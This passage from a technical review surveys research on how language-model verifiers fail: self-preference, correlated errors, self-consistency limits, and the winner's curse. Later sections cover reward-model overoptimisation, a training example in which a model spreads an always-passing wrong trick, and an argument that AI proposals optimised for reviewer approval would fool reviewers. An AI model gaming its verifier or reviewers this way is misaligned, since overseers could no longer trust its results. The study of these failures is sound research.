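Lu and colleagues suspected that the newer models had already checked their work before giving their final answers. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A phrase count is a crude measure of checking, but self-checking would explain why a stronger generator's remaining errors are harder for similar models to catch. Suppose a model's first drafts are wrong 40% of the time, and its own check catches and corrects 70% of the mistakes. Only 12% of the finished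 solutions are wrong, but all of those have already passed the check, so repeating it would catch none of them. A model from another family that misses different kinds of mistakes might still catch some.

Verification also helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Even on mathematics and puzzles, models gained little from checking their own work.

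Family is only a rough stand-in for resemblance, so the researchers also measured how alike two models' solutions were. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. If e_S(x) and e_V(x) are the vectors for the solutions that the generator and the verifier write to problem x, the similarity score is

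similarity = the mean over problems of e_S(x)·e_V(x) / (|e_S(x)| |e_V(x)|)

Each term is 1 when the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The researchers computed the score for 12 of the smaller models, which they had also used to test whether computed gain predicts the benefit of resampling. These gave 24 pairs within families and 108 across families. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from generators that were more similar to them. The gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a strong relationship.

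### Separating strength from resemblance

A generator may be hard to check because it is strong, in which case every verifier should struggle with its errors, or because it resembles the verifier, in which case a different verifier should do better. Most of Lu and colleagues' results fit either explanation. They found that a better model's FPR can go up when it checks its own solutions, but goes down when it checks those of other families. This could happen without any bias towards its own work if strong generators simply make subtler errors. A better model that checks itself has more skill but also faces subtler errors, whereas when it checks other families, it faces much the same mix of solutions as any other verifier. The similarity scores don't separate the two explanations either, because two strong models that usually reach the right answer will tend to write similar solutions.

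A further check in the same paper comes closer to separating the two. For each verifier-generator pair, the researchers calculated the log-likelihood per word fragment that the verifier assigns to the generator's solutions, which is higher when the text is closer to what the verifier would have written. Some generators write text that every model finds predictable, so the researchers subtracted each generator's average over all verifiers. This roughly amounts to comparing different verifiers on the same generator, which largely removes the effect of the generator's strength. Across families, a line fitted to the results had a slope of +0.459 for the FPR and −0.183 for the gain. Within families, the FPR also rose, with a slope of +0.238, but the slope for the gain was +0.043, which is close to zero and opposite in sign to what the theory predicts. The verifiers may still have differed in how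 lenient they were.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, controlled for both the generator and the verifier. They gave six models medical images with questions about them, collected the wrong answers, and had every model judge wrong answers from all six without being told where they came from. In outline, their statistical model is

log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = v + g + s

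where v is the leniency of the verifier, g measures how easily the generator's errors pass with any verifier, and s applies only when the two are the same model. An effect of strength would show up in g. The effect of judging one's own errors is s, reported as the odds ratio e^s, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 93%. So the generator's resemblance to the verifier matters even at fixed strength, at least in the extreme case where they are the same model. However, the models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and reading a medical image differs from following a proof.

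Jin and colleagues also found that much of this can be explained without favouritism towards a familiar answer. When a model solved a question again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. A verifier that solved each problem afresh and compared answers would therefore have accepted most of these errors.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) compares two models from different developers, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4, as judges of factual claims. It reports that the two agreed on wrong statements more often than chance would predict on all three datasets. A verifier from another model family may be less prone to a generator's mistakes, but its errors aren't independent of the generator's.

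Anyone choosing a verifier therefore needs to know its FPR on the errors that their generator actually makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), which studies systems in which a candidate must pass several checks, argues that mistakes planted by researchers or taken from another model are no substitute. Even an FPR measured on the generator's own errors can mislead, because it is an average. Suppose 10% of the errors always fool the verifier and the other 90% each fool it one time in five, which gives an FPR of 0.28. Nearly 11% of the errors would survive three runs of the verifier, and almost all of those would be errors that it can never catch. Treating the three runs as independent would give an estimate of only 2% (0.28³).

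*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites Zhou and colleagues as evidence that this uncatchable share of errors grows as generators get stronger. But their true negative rates (TNRs) are averages, which would also fall if every error became somewhat harder to catch. In that case, repeated checks would still help.

### Larger and newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons are well behind the current frontier. Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of their study with the same 15 generators but stronger verifiers: two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict and, for mathematics, Qwen3-235B. TNR still fell as generators got stronger. The one change was that the reasoning models' TNR was higher on easier problems. The overall pattern also held with two other prompts, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem first.

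The closest replication with stronger generators is *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs for 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests, and the researchers kept 200 solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps, so the results don't depend on matching final answers to a key. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest generator, with only 4 of its 72 solutions correct throughout. When the three models marked the same steps, each caught errors most easily in Claude's solutions.

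The ordering was less consistent among the strongest models. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, both for GPT-5 and for Gemini itself. Similarity between verifier and generator could explain why Gemini struggled with its own errors, but it can't explain why GPT-5 struggled with them, since GPT-5 did better on its own errors than on Gemini's. It seems that a model can make errors that are unusually hard to catch without being the strongest solver.

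The marking rules may also have helped the verifiers judge Claude's work. Any step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong, so a verifier that noticed one early error could correctly reject many of the steps after it. Pandit and colleagues used only three generators, so they can confirm the direction of the effect on the frontier models of 2025 but not how steeply TNR falls as generators get stronger.

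Evidence suggests that a verifier's main weakness is sometimes false rejection rather than false acceptance. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write programs to check the work of AI agents. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but every model's programs had a higher TNR (79.2% to 96.3%) than TPR (21.1% to 70.2%). Most of the valid solutions that didn't pass were explicitly rejected rather than left without a decision. Writing a checking program differs from reading a solution and judging it. A program that accepts only one way of doing a task will reject valid alternatives however strong the agent that produced them, so it could do worse on a better generator because that generator finds solutions the program's author didn't expect.

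## What matters is whether candidates differ by noise or by structure

Two equally strong generators working on the same task can still give a verifier very different problems. Twelve wrong answers to an algebra question might contain twelve unrelated slips, or the same misreading twelve times. Twelve essay drafts might range from poor to excellent, or be so alike that ranking them is little better than chance. A third account of what makes verification hard is therefore based on how the candidates differ. Some differences are noise, meaning that they are unrelated to quality or small compared with the verifier's own error. Others are structured, meaning that a systematic feature separates one group of candidates from another, and that feature may help or mislead the verifier.

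### Ranking candidates of similar quality

The case of noise has a simple model. Each candidate has a true quality X, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_G, the generator's spread. The verifier returns a score

Y = X + ε

where the error ε is also normal, has mean zero and standard deviation σ_V, and is independent of quality. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from What We HAVE*, use this model to explain why a robot does better when a verifier chooses among its proposed actions.

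Take two candidates, and let D be the difference in their true quality and E the difference in the verifier's errors. The verifier ranks the pair correctly when D + E has the same sign as D. D has spread √2·σ_G and E has spread √2·σ_V. After dividing each by its own spread, we can plot the two as a point in the plane that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. When D is positive, the point lies somewhere in the half-circle from −90° to 90°, and the ranking is correct if its direction is above −arctan(σ_G/σ_V). Negative D is the mirror image. So

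chance of ranking a pair correctly = 1/2 + arctan(σ_G/σ_V)/π

For best-of-N selection, let m_N be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.87 for 20 and 3.24 for 1,000. The scores have spread √(σ_G² + σ_V²), so the top score lies m_N·√(σ_G² + σ_V²) above the mean on average. Only part of that lead is real. A candidate that scores y has an expected quality of

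μ + (y − μ)·σ_G²/(σ_G² + σ_V²)

Multiplying the expected lead by this fraction gives

expected quality of the pick − μ = m_N·σ_G²/√(σ_G² + σ_V²)

The table applies these formulas to one verifier, with σ_V = 0.5, choosing among 20 candidates from two generators.

| | σ_G = 1 | σ_G = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 85% | 56% |
| Score of the pick, above the mean | 2.09 | 0.95 |
| True quality of the pick, above the mean | 1.67 | 0.04 |
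| True quality of a perfect verifier's pick, above the mean | 1.87 | 0.19 |

The verifier makes errors of the same size in both columns. It looks competent with the first generator and nearly useless with the second only because the second generator's candidates are closer together. Even with 1,000 candidates from the second generator, the gain is still only 0.06.

A pair accuracy of 56% is less harmful than it sounds, though, because choosing the wrong candidate loses little quality when the candidates are nearly equal. A perfect verifier would do 0.20 better than this one on the first generator and 0.15 better on the second, even though this one ranks fewer pairs correctly on the second.

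Scoring each candidate repeatedly can help if the errors are independent. Averaging k readings then cuts σ_V to σ_V/√k, so the verifier would need 100 readings per candidate to rank 85% of the second generator's pairs correctly. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that the verifier repeats every time it scores a particular candidate.

Close candidates are also easier to rank than the model implies if the verifier misjudges all of them in the same way. A teacher who marks every essay too generously can still rank them correctly. If the errors on different candidates have correlation r, the shared part cancels out of every comparison, and σ_V·√(1 − r) replaces σ_V in the formulas for pair accuracy and gain. With r = 0.96, the verifier in the table would rank 75% of the second generator's pairs correctly instead of 56%.

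### The winner's curse

The highest-scoring candidate tends to owe part of its lead to a lucky error. On a candidate picked at random, the verifier's error averages zero, but on the winner it averages

m_N·σ_V²/√(σ_G² + σ_V²)

This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. In the example, the winner's score overstates its quality by about 0.4 with the first generator and 0.9 with the second.

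Someone who knows both spreads can correct for this by shrinking the score towards the mean. A score one point above the mean predicts quality 0.80 points above the mean for the first generator and 0.04 points above it for the second. A correction fitted to one generator is therefore wrong for another, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

More draws make the overstatement larger. Going from 20 to 1,000 candidates from the second generator raises the winner's average score from 0.95 to 1.65 above the mean, but raises its true quality only from 0.04 to 0.06. In this model, true quality never falls as N grows, because a higher score always means a higher expected quality. This may not hold if the verifier has a systematic error that grows with the score.

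Li and colleagues checked their formula by simulation. In each of 10,000 trials they drew N candidates, scored each one by adding a normally distributed error to its quality, and recorded how much better the top-scoring candidate was than the first one drawn. The average improvement stayed close to the formula's prediction as they varied N, σ_G and σ_V. They also tried a quality distribution with two overlapping humps, as when a generator proposes both pushing and pulling a door. Another was uniform between 0 and 1, where the improvement became significant at about ten candidates.

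A further simulation dropped the additive error and specified only how often the verifier ranks a pair correctly. The improvement became significant once that rate passed about 60%. But a verifier's pair accuracy varies with the generator, as the table shows, so passing this threshold with one generator doesn't establish that the verifier will work with another. All the simulations used errors that the researchers generated themselves, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show whether a real verifier's errors behave like independent noise.

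### What the evidence can separate

When a verifier judges whether an answer is right or wrong, the evidence it uses limits its accuracy. For any one problem, no answer is both correct and wrong, so a verifier with all the relevant information and unlimited time could in principle separate the two groups perfectly. Real verifiers have only partial evidence, such as the results of some tests, a final answer, or whatever a model detects in one reading, and a correct candidate and a wrong one can produce the same evidence.

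Let P₁(e) be the share of a generator's correct candidates that produce evidence e, and P₀(e) the share of its wrong ones. A verifier that accepts some set S of evidence has a TPR of P₁(S) and an FPR of P₀(S), so

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (P₁(S) − P₀(S))/2

The largest possible value of P₁(S) − P₀(S) is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or TV. It equals half the sum of |P₁(e) − P₀(e)| over all values of e, and a verifier reaches it by accepting exactly when P₁(e) is greater than P₀(e). So

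best possible balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

Suppose a verifier sees only how many of two tests a program passes, and correct programs occasionally fail one by running out of time.

| Tests passed | Correct programs | Wrong programs, generator A | Wrong programs, generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

For generator A, TV is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, so the best balanced accuracy is 0.80. For generator B, TV is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1, so the best is 0.55. Accepting only programs that pass both tests achieves these accuracies, and no other rule based on the same two results can do better.

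Li and colleagues' work on robots shows how extra evidence can change the limit. A closed door may look the same whether it opens by pushing or pulling. If the two kinds are equally common, the TV between right and wrong actions is zero for a verifier given only a picture of the door. If the verifier also receives a record of a failed push, it can identify pulling as the right action. The researchers built a verifier that uses past attempts. With it, their simulated robot failed to fully open 2% of objects, compared with 20% for a generator that received the same history but had no verifier.

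The bound describes a verifier that makes the best possible use of the evidence, and a real verifier may do much worse. A structured difference between candidates helps when the verifier notices the feature that differs and interprets it correctly. Examples of such features are the contradictions and arithmetic errors that Zhou and colleagues found in weak generators' solutions.

A verifier that reverses a feature's relation to correctness can do worse than guessing, with a balanced accuracy as low as 1/2 − TV/2. The implicit reward models that scored reworded disagreement above reworded agreement did worse than guessing for this reason.

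### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

Random variation makes candidates of nearly equal quality hard to rank, but it makes wrong answers easier to detect. If a generator makes random errors, its wrong answers tend to differ from one another, while its correct answers all agree. A widely used method called self-consistency relies on this pattern. It samples a model several times and returns the most common answer, so no one has to inspect any individual solution.

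Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a problem. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over 20 values, each value turns up only 3% of the time, and a vote over 15 samples picks the right answer more than nine times in ten. If its wrong answers are all the same, the vote is right only 21% of the time, even though the model is still right on 40% of single samples. Taking more samples would make the vote even less accurate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small language models, voting lowered accuracy on most problems in a set of hard science questions.

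Noise can be in the generator or in the verifier, and the two are easy to confuse. A random slip is noise in the generator, and it is visible when other samples don't share it. The scoring model above concerns noise in the verifier, which hides small differences in quality. Comparing twelve answers to a sum can reveal the odd ones out, but comparing twelve equally competent essays doesn't help identify the best one, because good essays don't converge on a single right answer.

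Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that such comparisons miss. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and drew 15 more answers at random. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. They called any other error inconsistent. They counted both types in nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger share of the larger models' errors were therefore the kind that resampling can't expose.

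The researchers then tested four kinds of error detector. The first uses the probability that the model gave its answer. The second asks the model whether its answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies across samples. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so that 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions:

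| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe, with a second model's activations | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. The samples all agree, so their entropy is close to zero, whereas the samples behind a correct answer sometimes vary. The other rows are more informative, because the definition doesn't require a probe to do worse on errors that repeat. The probe had access to far more than the wording of the answer, and these errors were still harder for it to distinguish from correct answers.

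Adding a second model helped. For the last row, the researchers had Qwen2.5-14B read Llama's answers, trained another probe on Qwen's activations, and combined the two scores. They tried this because models seldom repeat each other's errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This looks like the opposite result, but the 87% covers only models that failed, while the 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen repeated an error, including those that Llama answered correctly. The legal test was also multiple choice, which leaves few ways to be wrong. A vote among its 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model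 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models may explain part of that shortfall, but voting should have helped much more if the 15 models' errors had been independent.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, puts a number on what voting between models can't catch. Suppose M models answer a question, each is right with probability p, and a wrong model gives one particular attractive answer with probability s. Then

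chance that all M models agree on the same wrong answer = s^M × the average of (1 − p)^M over questions

A rule based only on agreement can't detect these cases. With four models that are each right half the time, the chance that all four give the same wrong answer is 0.4% if s is 0.5 and 6% if s is 1. In Liu's tests with models from four developers, all the models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions with ten options, 3.0% of graduate science questions and none of the questions from two editions of the AIME mathematics contest. Liu concludes that the problem is near zero for contest mathematics, where wrong answers scatter. But the rate was 4.0% on another set of olympiad problems, higher than on the science questions, so the subject alone doesn't determine the rate.

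The same tests show how much scatter helps when it exists. Liu gave each selection method the same 12 candidates per problem, all from Qwen3-235B. On the 2024 AIME, that model's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. The answer that most of the four models reached independently was right 56.7% of the time, the most that any selector could have achieved with those candidates. The AIME had only 30 problems, so the exact size of this gain is uncertain. On the science questions, the same method raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 35.9%, although 53.0% of the problems had a correct candidate.

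Even a change in how one model works can rearrange its errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with themselves, switching their written reasoning on or off. Each answered the problems eight times in each mode. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random would match:

collision index = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

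where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is how many of them give answer a. With six wrong answers, four of them identical and the other two different, the index is 12/30, or 0.4.

Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, the index rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems on which both modes had made at least two errors, so the increase wasn't just due to the reasoning mode failing on different problems. But voting didn't become less useful overall. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which most samples were wrong from 37% to 14%, and on the mathematics problems voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

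### A false premise on both sides

A repeated error is hard to detect because nothing in the samples contradicts it. If the verifier and generator share a false assumption, the evidence can also support the wrong answer. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) created this situation by adding a false statement to the descriptions of programming tasks from three benchmarks, for instance that the input list is sorted in ascending order. The hidden tests that decided whether a program was correct stayed the same. As a control, the study also added a true but irrelevant statement.

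Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and others with about 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 64 programs per task. A verifier given the same task description then wrote tests, and the selector returned the program that passed the largest share of them. The researchers called the result a trap if that program was wrong even though one of the 64 was correct.

The false statement lowered the share of correct selections in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark tested, by 8.4 percentage points on average. Traps became more common in all eleven, by 4.3 points on average, although the increase was statistically significant in only four individually. The selector is right only when a correct program exists and the selector picks it, so the share of correct selections equals the share of tasks with a correct program minus the share of traps. About half of the fall therefore came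 from fewer tasks having a correct program, and the rest came from the selector passing over correct programs more often.

The verifier's tests show how this happened. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote tests for one benchmark without the false statement, 40.6% of the list inputs were unsorted. With the false statement, 21.8% were unsorted, and with the irrelevant statement, 41.8% were. An unsorted list would expose a program that relies on sorted input. If every test uses sorted lists, that program can pass and fail exactly the same tests as one that doesn't rely on the order. He and colleagues point out that a selector working only from those results can't tell such candidates apart. In the terms of the bound, the two programs give identical evidence, so the selector has to break the tie by a rule unrelated to correctness.

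Missing tests can't explain every trap. In one case the researchers traced, the wrong program scored higher than a correct one, so the correct program must have failed at least one of the verifier's tests. If the hidden tests correctly classified that program, the expected result in the test it failed was wrong.

To separate the verifier's effect from the generator's, the researchers kept the programs fixed and removed the false statement only from the verifier's instructions. The trap rate fell by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on which of three models wrote the tests. Writing more tests under the false statement helped little, and going from 5 to 30 per task left the trap rate on one benchmark unchanged. The added tests came from the same narrow range, so they couldn't separate the candidates either. Replacing the final choice with a check that didn't rely on the false statement raised the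 share of correct selections from 77.0% to 81.8% in the setting they examined most closely.

Shared premises cause trouble in practice when the generator and the verifier work from the same mistaken instructions, because their agreement is then no evidence that the instructions were right. This is a problem even if, as one could argue, these programs weren't really wrong. A programmer who has been told that the lists are sorted may reasonably rely on it, and the fault then lies with whoever wrote the description.

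Changing how a model generates candidates can also reverse what a signal indicates. In Althoubi's experiments with the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher probability for the final answer meant the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. A verifier that learned to trust confident answers with reasoning off would have tended to favor wrong answers from the same network with reasoning on.

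### Near-correct solutions

A solution can be nearly identical to a correct one and still be wrong, for instance because of a single reversed sign. The evidence that distinguishes the two may then be very slight. In the scoring model, by contrast, close candidates are almost equally good.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* tested language models on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, and found that they were often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks. The models failed to detect small, local errors in near-correct solutions, and they accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. Both results would make sense if the models judged solutions by general impression, because a local error barely changes that impression and the flawed solution would get nearly the same verdict as the correct one it resembles.

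*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case of this, using solutions with correct final answers but flawed reasoning. It took correct solutions to mathematics problems and introduced one of four flaws by dropping a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3. A grade counted as right if it was below 3 for a flawed solution or exactly 3 for a sound one, so a model only had to detect that something was wrong.

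All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also judged solutions well when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. When a right answer followed flawed reasoning, GPT-5 judged only 51.6% correctly, and the best of the nine, Claude Fable 5, judged 83.4% correctly. The models caught most circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

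A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares final answers would fail on every one of these flawed solutions, because they reach the same final answer as sound ones. The models' written reasoning shows that they often did this, or noticed something odd and invented a justification for it. To test whether the answer itself influenced the verdict, the researchers took several open models and replaced the internal activations produced by a valid final answer with those produced by an invalid one. This changed the verdict in a substantial share of cases. The models had the full text of every flawed solution, so their errors came from how they evaluated it.

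People did better by comparison. Among 195 American adults, accuracy was 80.8% at solving problems and 74.5% at judging flawed solutions with right answers. But they worked only on school-level problems, while the models also faced harder ones. People were also close to guessing when a step was missing. Whether a missing step counts as a flaw depends partly on the reader's standards, since mathematicians often leave out steps they consider inessential. The researchers made the flaws by hand or with another model, so the figures don't measure how often a particular generator would produce them.

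Clearer standards can help somewhat. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models checked more accurately when given explicit criteria. But Sun and colleagues told the models that such reasoning counts as flawed and gave them six graded examples, and the models still gave full marks to many of the solutions.

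## Search against the verifier finds its mistakes

Most of the candidates described so far were generated independently of the verifier. But a developer may also use the verifier to pick the highest-scoring of a thousand candidates, or train a model on its verdicts for weeks. On a fourth view of what makes verification hard, whether the verifier is used in these ways matters more than the task, the generator's strength or how its candidates differ. A verifier's rare blind spots do little harm unless something steers candidates towards them, and a search for high scores does so because a wrong answer in a blind spot scores as well as a right one.

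### The counting argument

Alignment researchers have argued about this when discussing the plan to delegate their research to AI systems. One participant suggested that people might be good at judging proposals from humans trying to solve the problem, but bad at judging those from a somewhat superhuman model optimizing for the highest score. Human proposals contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected those mistakes for their ability to pass review.

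Another participant illustrated the point with made-up numbers. Take all strings of 10,000 bits, which is enough for about 200 words of plain text:

- There are 2^10,000 such strings.
- Perhaps 2^1,000 of them are coherent English.
- Of these, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer.
- Of the promising ones, 2^100 would actually work.

A system that picks at random among the promising proposals finds one that works with probability 2^100/2^200 = 2^−100, or about one in 10^30.

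By the usual measures, this reviewer is superb. Suppose a generator writes coherent English at random, and the reviewer approves every proposal that would work. The TPR is 1 and the FPR is about 2^−800. But the base rate is 2^−900, so

precision ≈ 2^−900 / (2^−900 + 2^−800) ≈ 2^−100

Honest researchers do far better with the same reviewer because they reach only a tiny part of the 2^200 persuasive ideas, and most of those they reach are among the 2^100 that work. A system that selects for appearance would need another 100 bits of selection towards truth, where each bit halves the number of options. Selecting harder for appearance can't provide those bits, because all 2^200 ideas are already persuasive.

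More careful review reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The same participant guessed that 2^300 proposals would pass a quick check during training, 2^250 would pass a day of study by a leading researcher, 2^200 would pass a month of study, and 2^150 would pass five years. If 2^100 proposals work, the selection still needed to separate them from the others that pass falls from 200 bits to 150, 100 and 50.

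A critic replied that persuasive but wrong proposals outnumber good ones for human authors too, yet some human proposals are good. The critic also found it implausible that the reviewer's skill should make so little difference until it is nearly perfect, and expected that when a review is long and includes well-informed opponents, doing good work soon becomes easier than fooling the reviewer. The defender of the argument answered that people can inspect the reasoning that led to their own proposals, so they can trust the process as well as the result.

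The critic is right that counting strings can't settle the matter. A count gives a probability only if the generator is equally likely to produce every promising string, and no real generator is. But the reply doesn't answer the original worry, which is about how the generator came to produce its proposals. As another participant pointed out, a model trained to imitate existing research would have roughly the same problem researchers have now, whereas a model trained on reviewers' ratings would be pushed towards whatever earns high ratings. We need experiments to find out how far that push goes wrong.

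### Ranking more candidates

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) gives an early measurement of how accuracy changes when a verifier chooses among more solutions. The researchers collected 8,500 school mathematics problems, had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions had reached the right answer. On new problems, the verifier chose one of N solutions, a method called best-of-N selection. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until N reached about 400 and then began to fall. The researchers suggest that a large enough search starts to find solutions that fool the verifier.

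This is plausible because Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They therefore suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse rules of thumb to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones. Such rules can work on typical solutions and fail on the unusual ones that appear only in a large sample.

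Random noise in the scores wouldn't explain the fall. In the model of normally distributed errors from the previous section, more draws exaggerate the winner's score but never lower its quality. A fall requires errors that become more common near the top of the ranking, and they can be very rare overall. Suppose 2% of a generator's candidates are correct, and one in a thousand is an impostor: a wrong answer that the verifier scores above everything else. Apart from the impostors, the verifier ranks every correct candidate above every wrong one. Then

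chance that the pick is correct = 0.999^N − 0.979^N

The first term is the chance that the N draws include no impostor. The second is the chance that they include neither an impostor nor a correct candidate.

| Candidates drawn (N) | 10 | 100 | 150 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pick is correct | 18% | 79% | 82% | 67% | 37% |

On candidates drawn one at a time, this verifier goes wrong once in a thousand. With 1,000 candidates to choose from, it goes wrong most of the time. (Resampling from a fixed generator has no such peak, because extra draws don't change the verifier's precision.)

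### Score and quality as the search goes further

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model's responses against one of the small models and scored the results with the large one.

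They measured how far the optimised generator π had moved from the original generator π₀ by

KL = the mean of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the outputs y of π

and used its square root, d, as the distance. For best-of-N selection, KL is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000. True quality R, measured from its starting value, followed two formulas:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

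reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In both formulas, α governs the early improvement and β governs the damage that comes with distance. Further search starts to hurt where the derivative is zero. For best-of-N this is at d = α/(2β), and all the improvement is gone at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, quality peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and all the improvement is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

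Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so results declined only after more search. The researchers attribute this decline mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after added length stops improving them.

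Gao and colleagues optimised two generators, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The larger one started out better and gained less, but true quality peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between score and true quality was almost the same too. In this experiment, the damage depended on how far the search had gone and hardly at all on the generator's size. They tested only two sizes, though, both very small by current standards, and they warn that the trend may break once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

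The falling part of the curve is usually called *overoptimisation*. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime where raising the measured reward strictly lowers the true one. Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the curve's exact shape.

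### Training on the verifier's verdicts

Developers now often train models with a verifier that returns only a verdict, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

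If the verifier's errors are random, a correct answer receives an average reward equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and a wrong one receives the false positive rate (FPR). The difference between them, Youden's J, shrinks as errors increase, but training still favours correct answers as long as J is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis by Rad and colleagues, which predicts that the model learns at a speed proportional to J, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative.

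Systematic false acceptances can behave differently, because a model can repeat an answer that exploits one. Suppose 1% of a model's answers use a trick that always passes and is always wrong, while 20% of its other answers are correct and pass. The FPR is then just over 1%. If the model is retrained to imitate its accepted answers, every answer that uses the trick is kept but only a fifth of the others are, so each round multiplies the odds of the trick by five. If the other answers get no better, the trick makes up 97% of answers after five rounds. The FPR is then about 98%, and accuracy has fallen from 20% to 0.6%.

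The verifier accepts the same answers as before, but training has made the generator more likely to produce the wrong ones it accepts. Random errors don't spread this way, because a wrong answer accepted by chance is no more likely than any other wrong answer to be accepted again.

The outcome also depends on whether the model learns to do the task honestly before the trick spreads. If it does, the trick loses most of its advantage. When honest attempts are right 90% of the time, each round multiplies the trick's odds by only 1.1.

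### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

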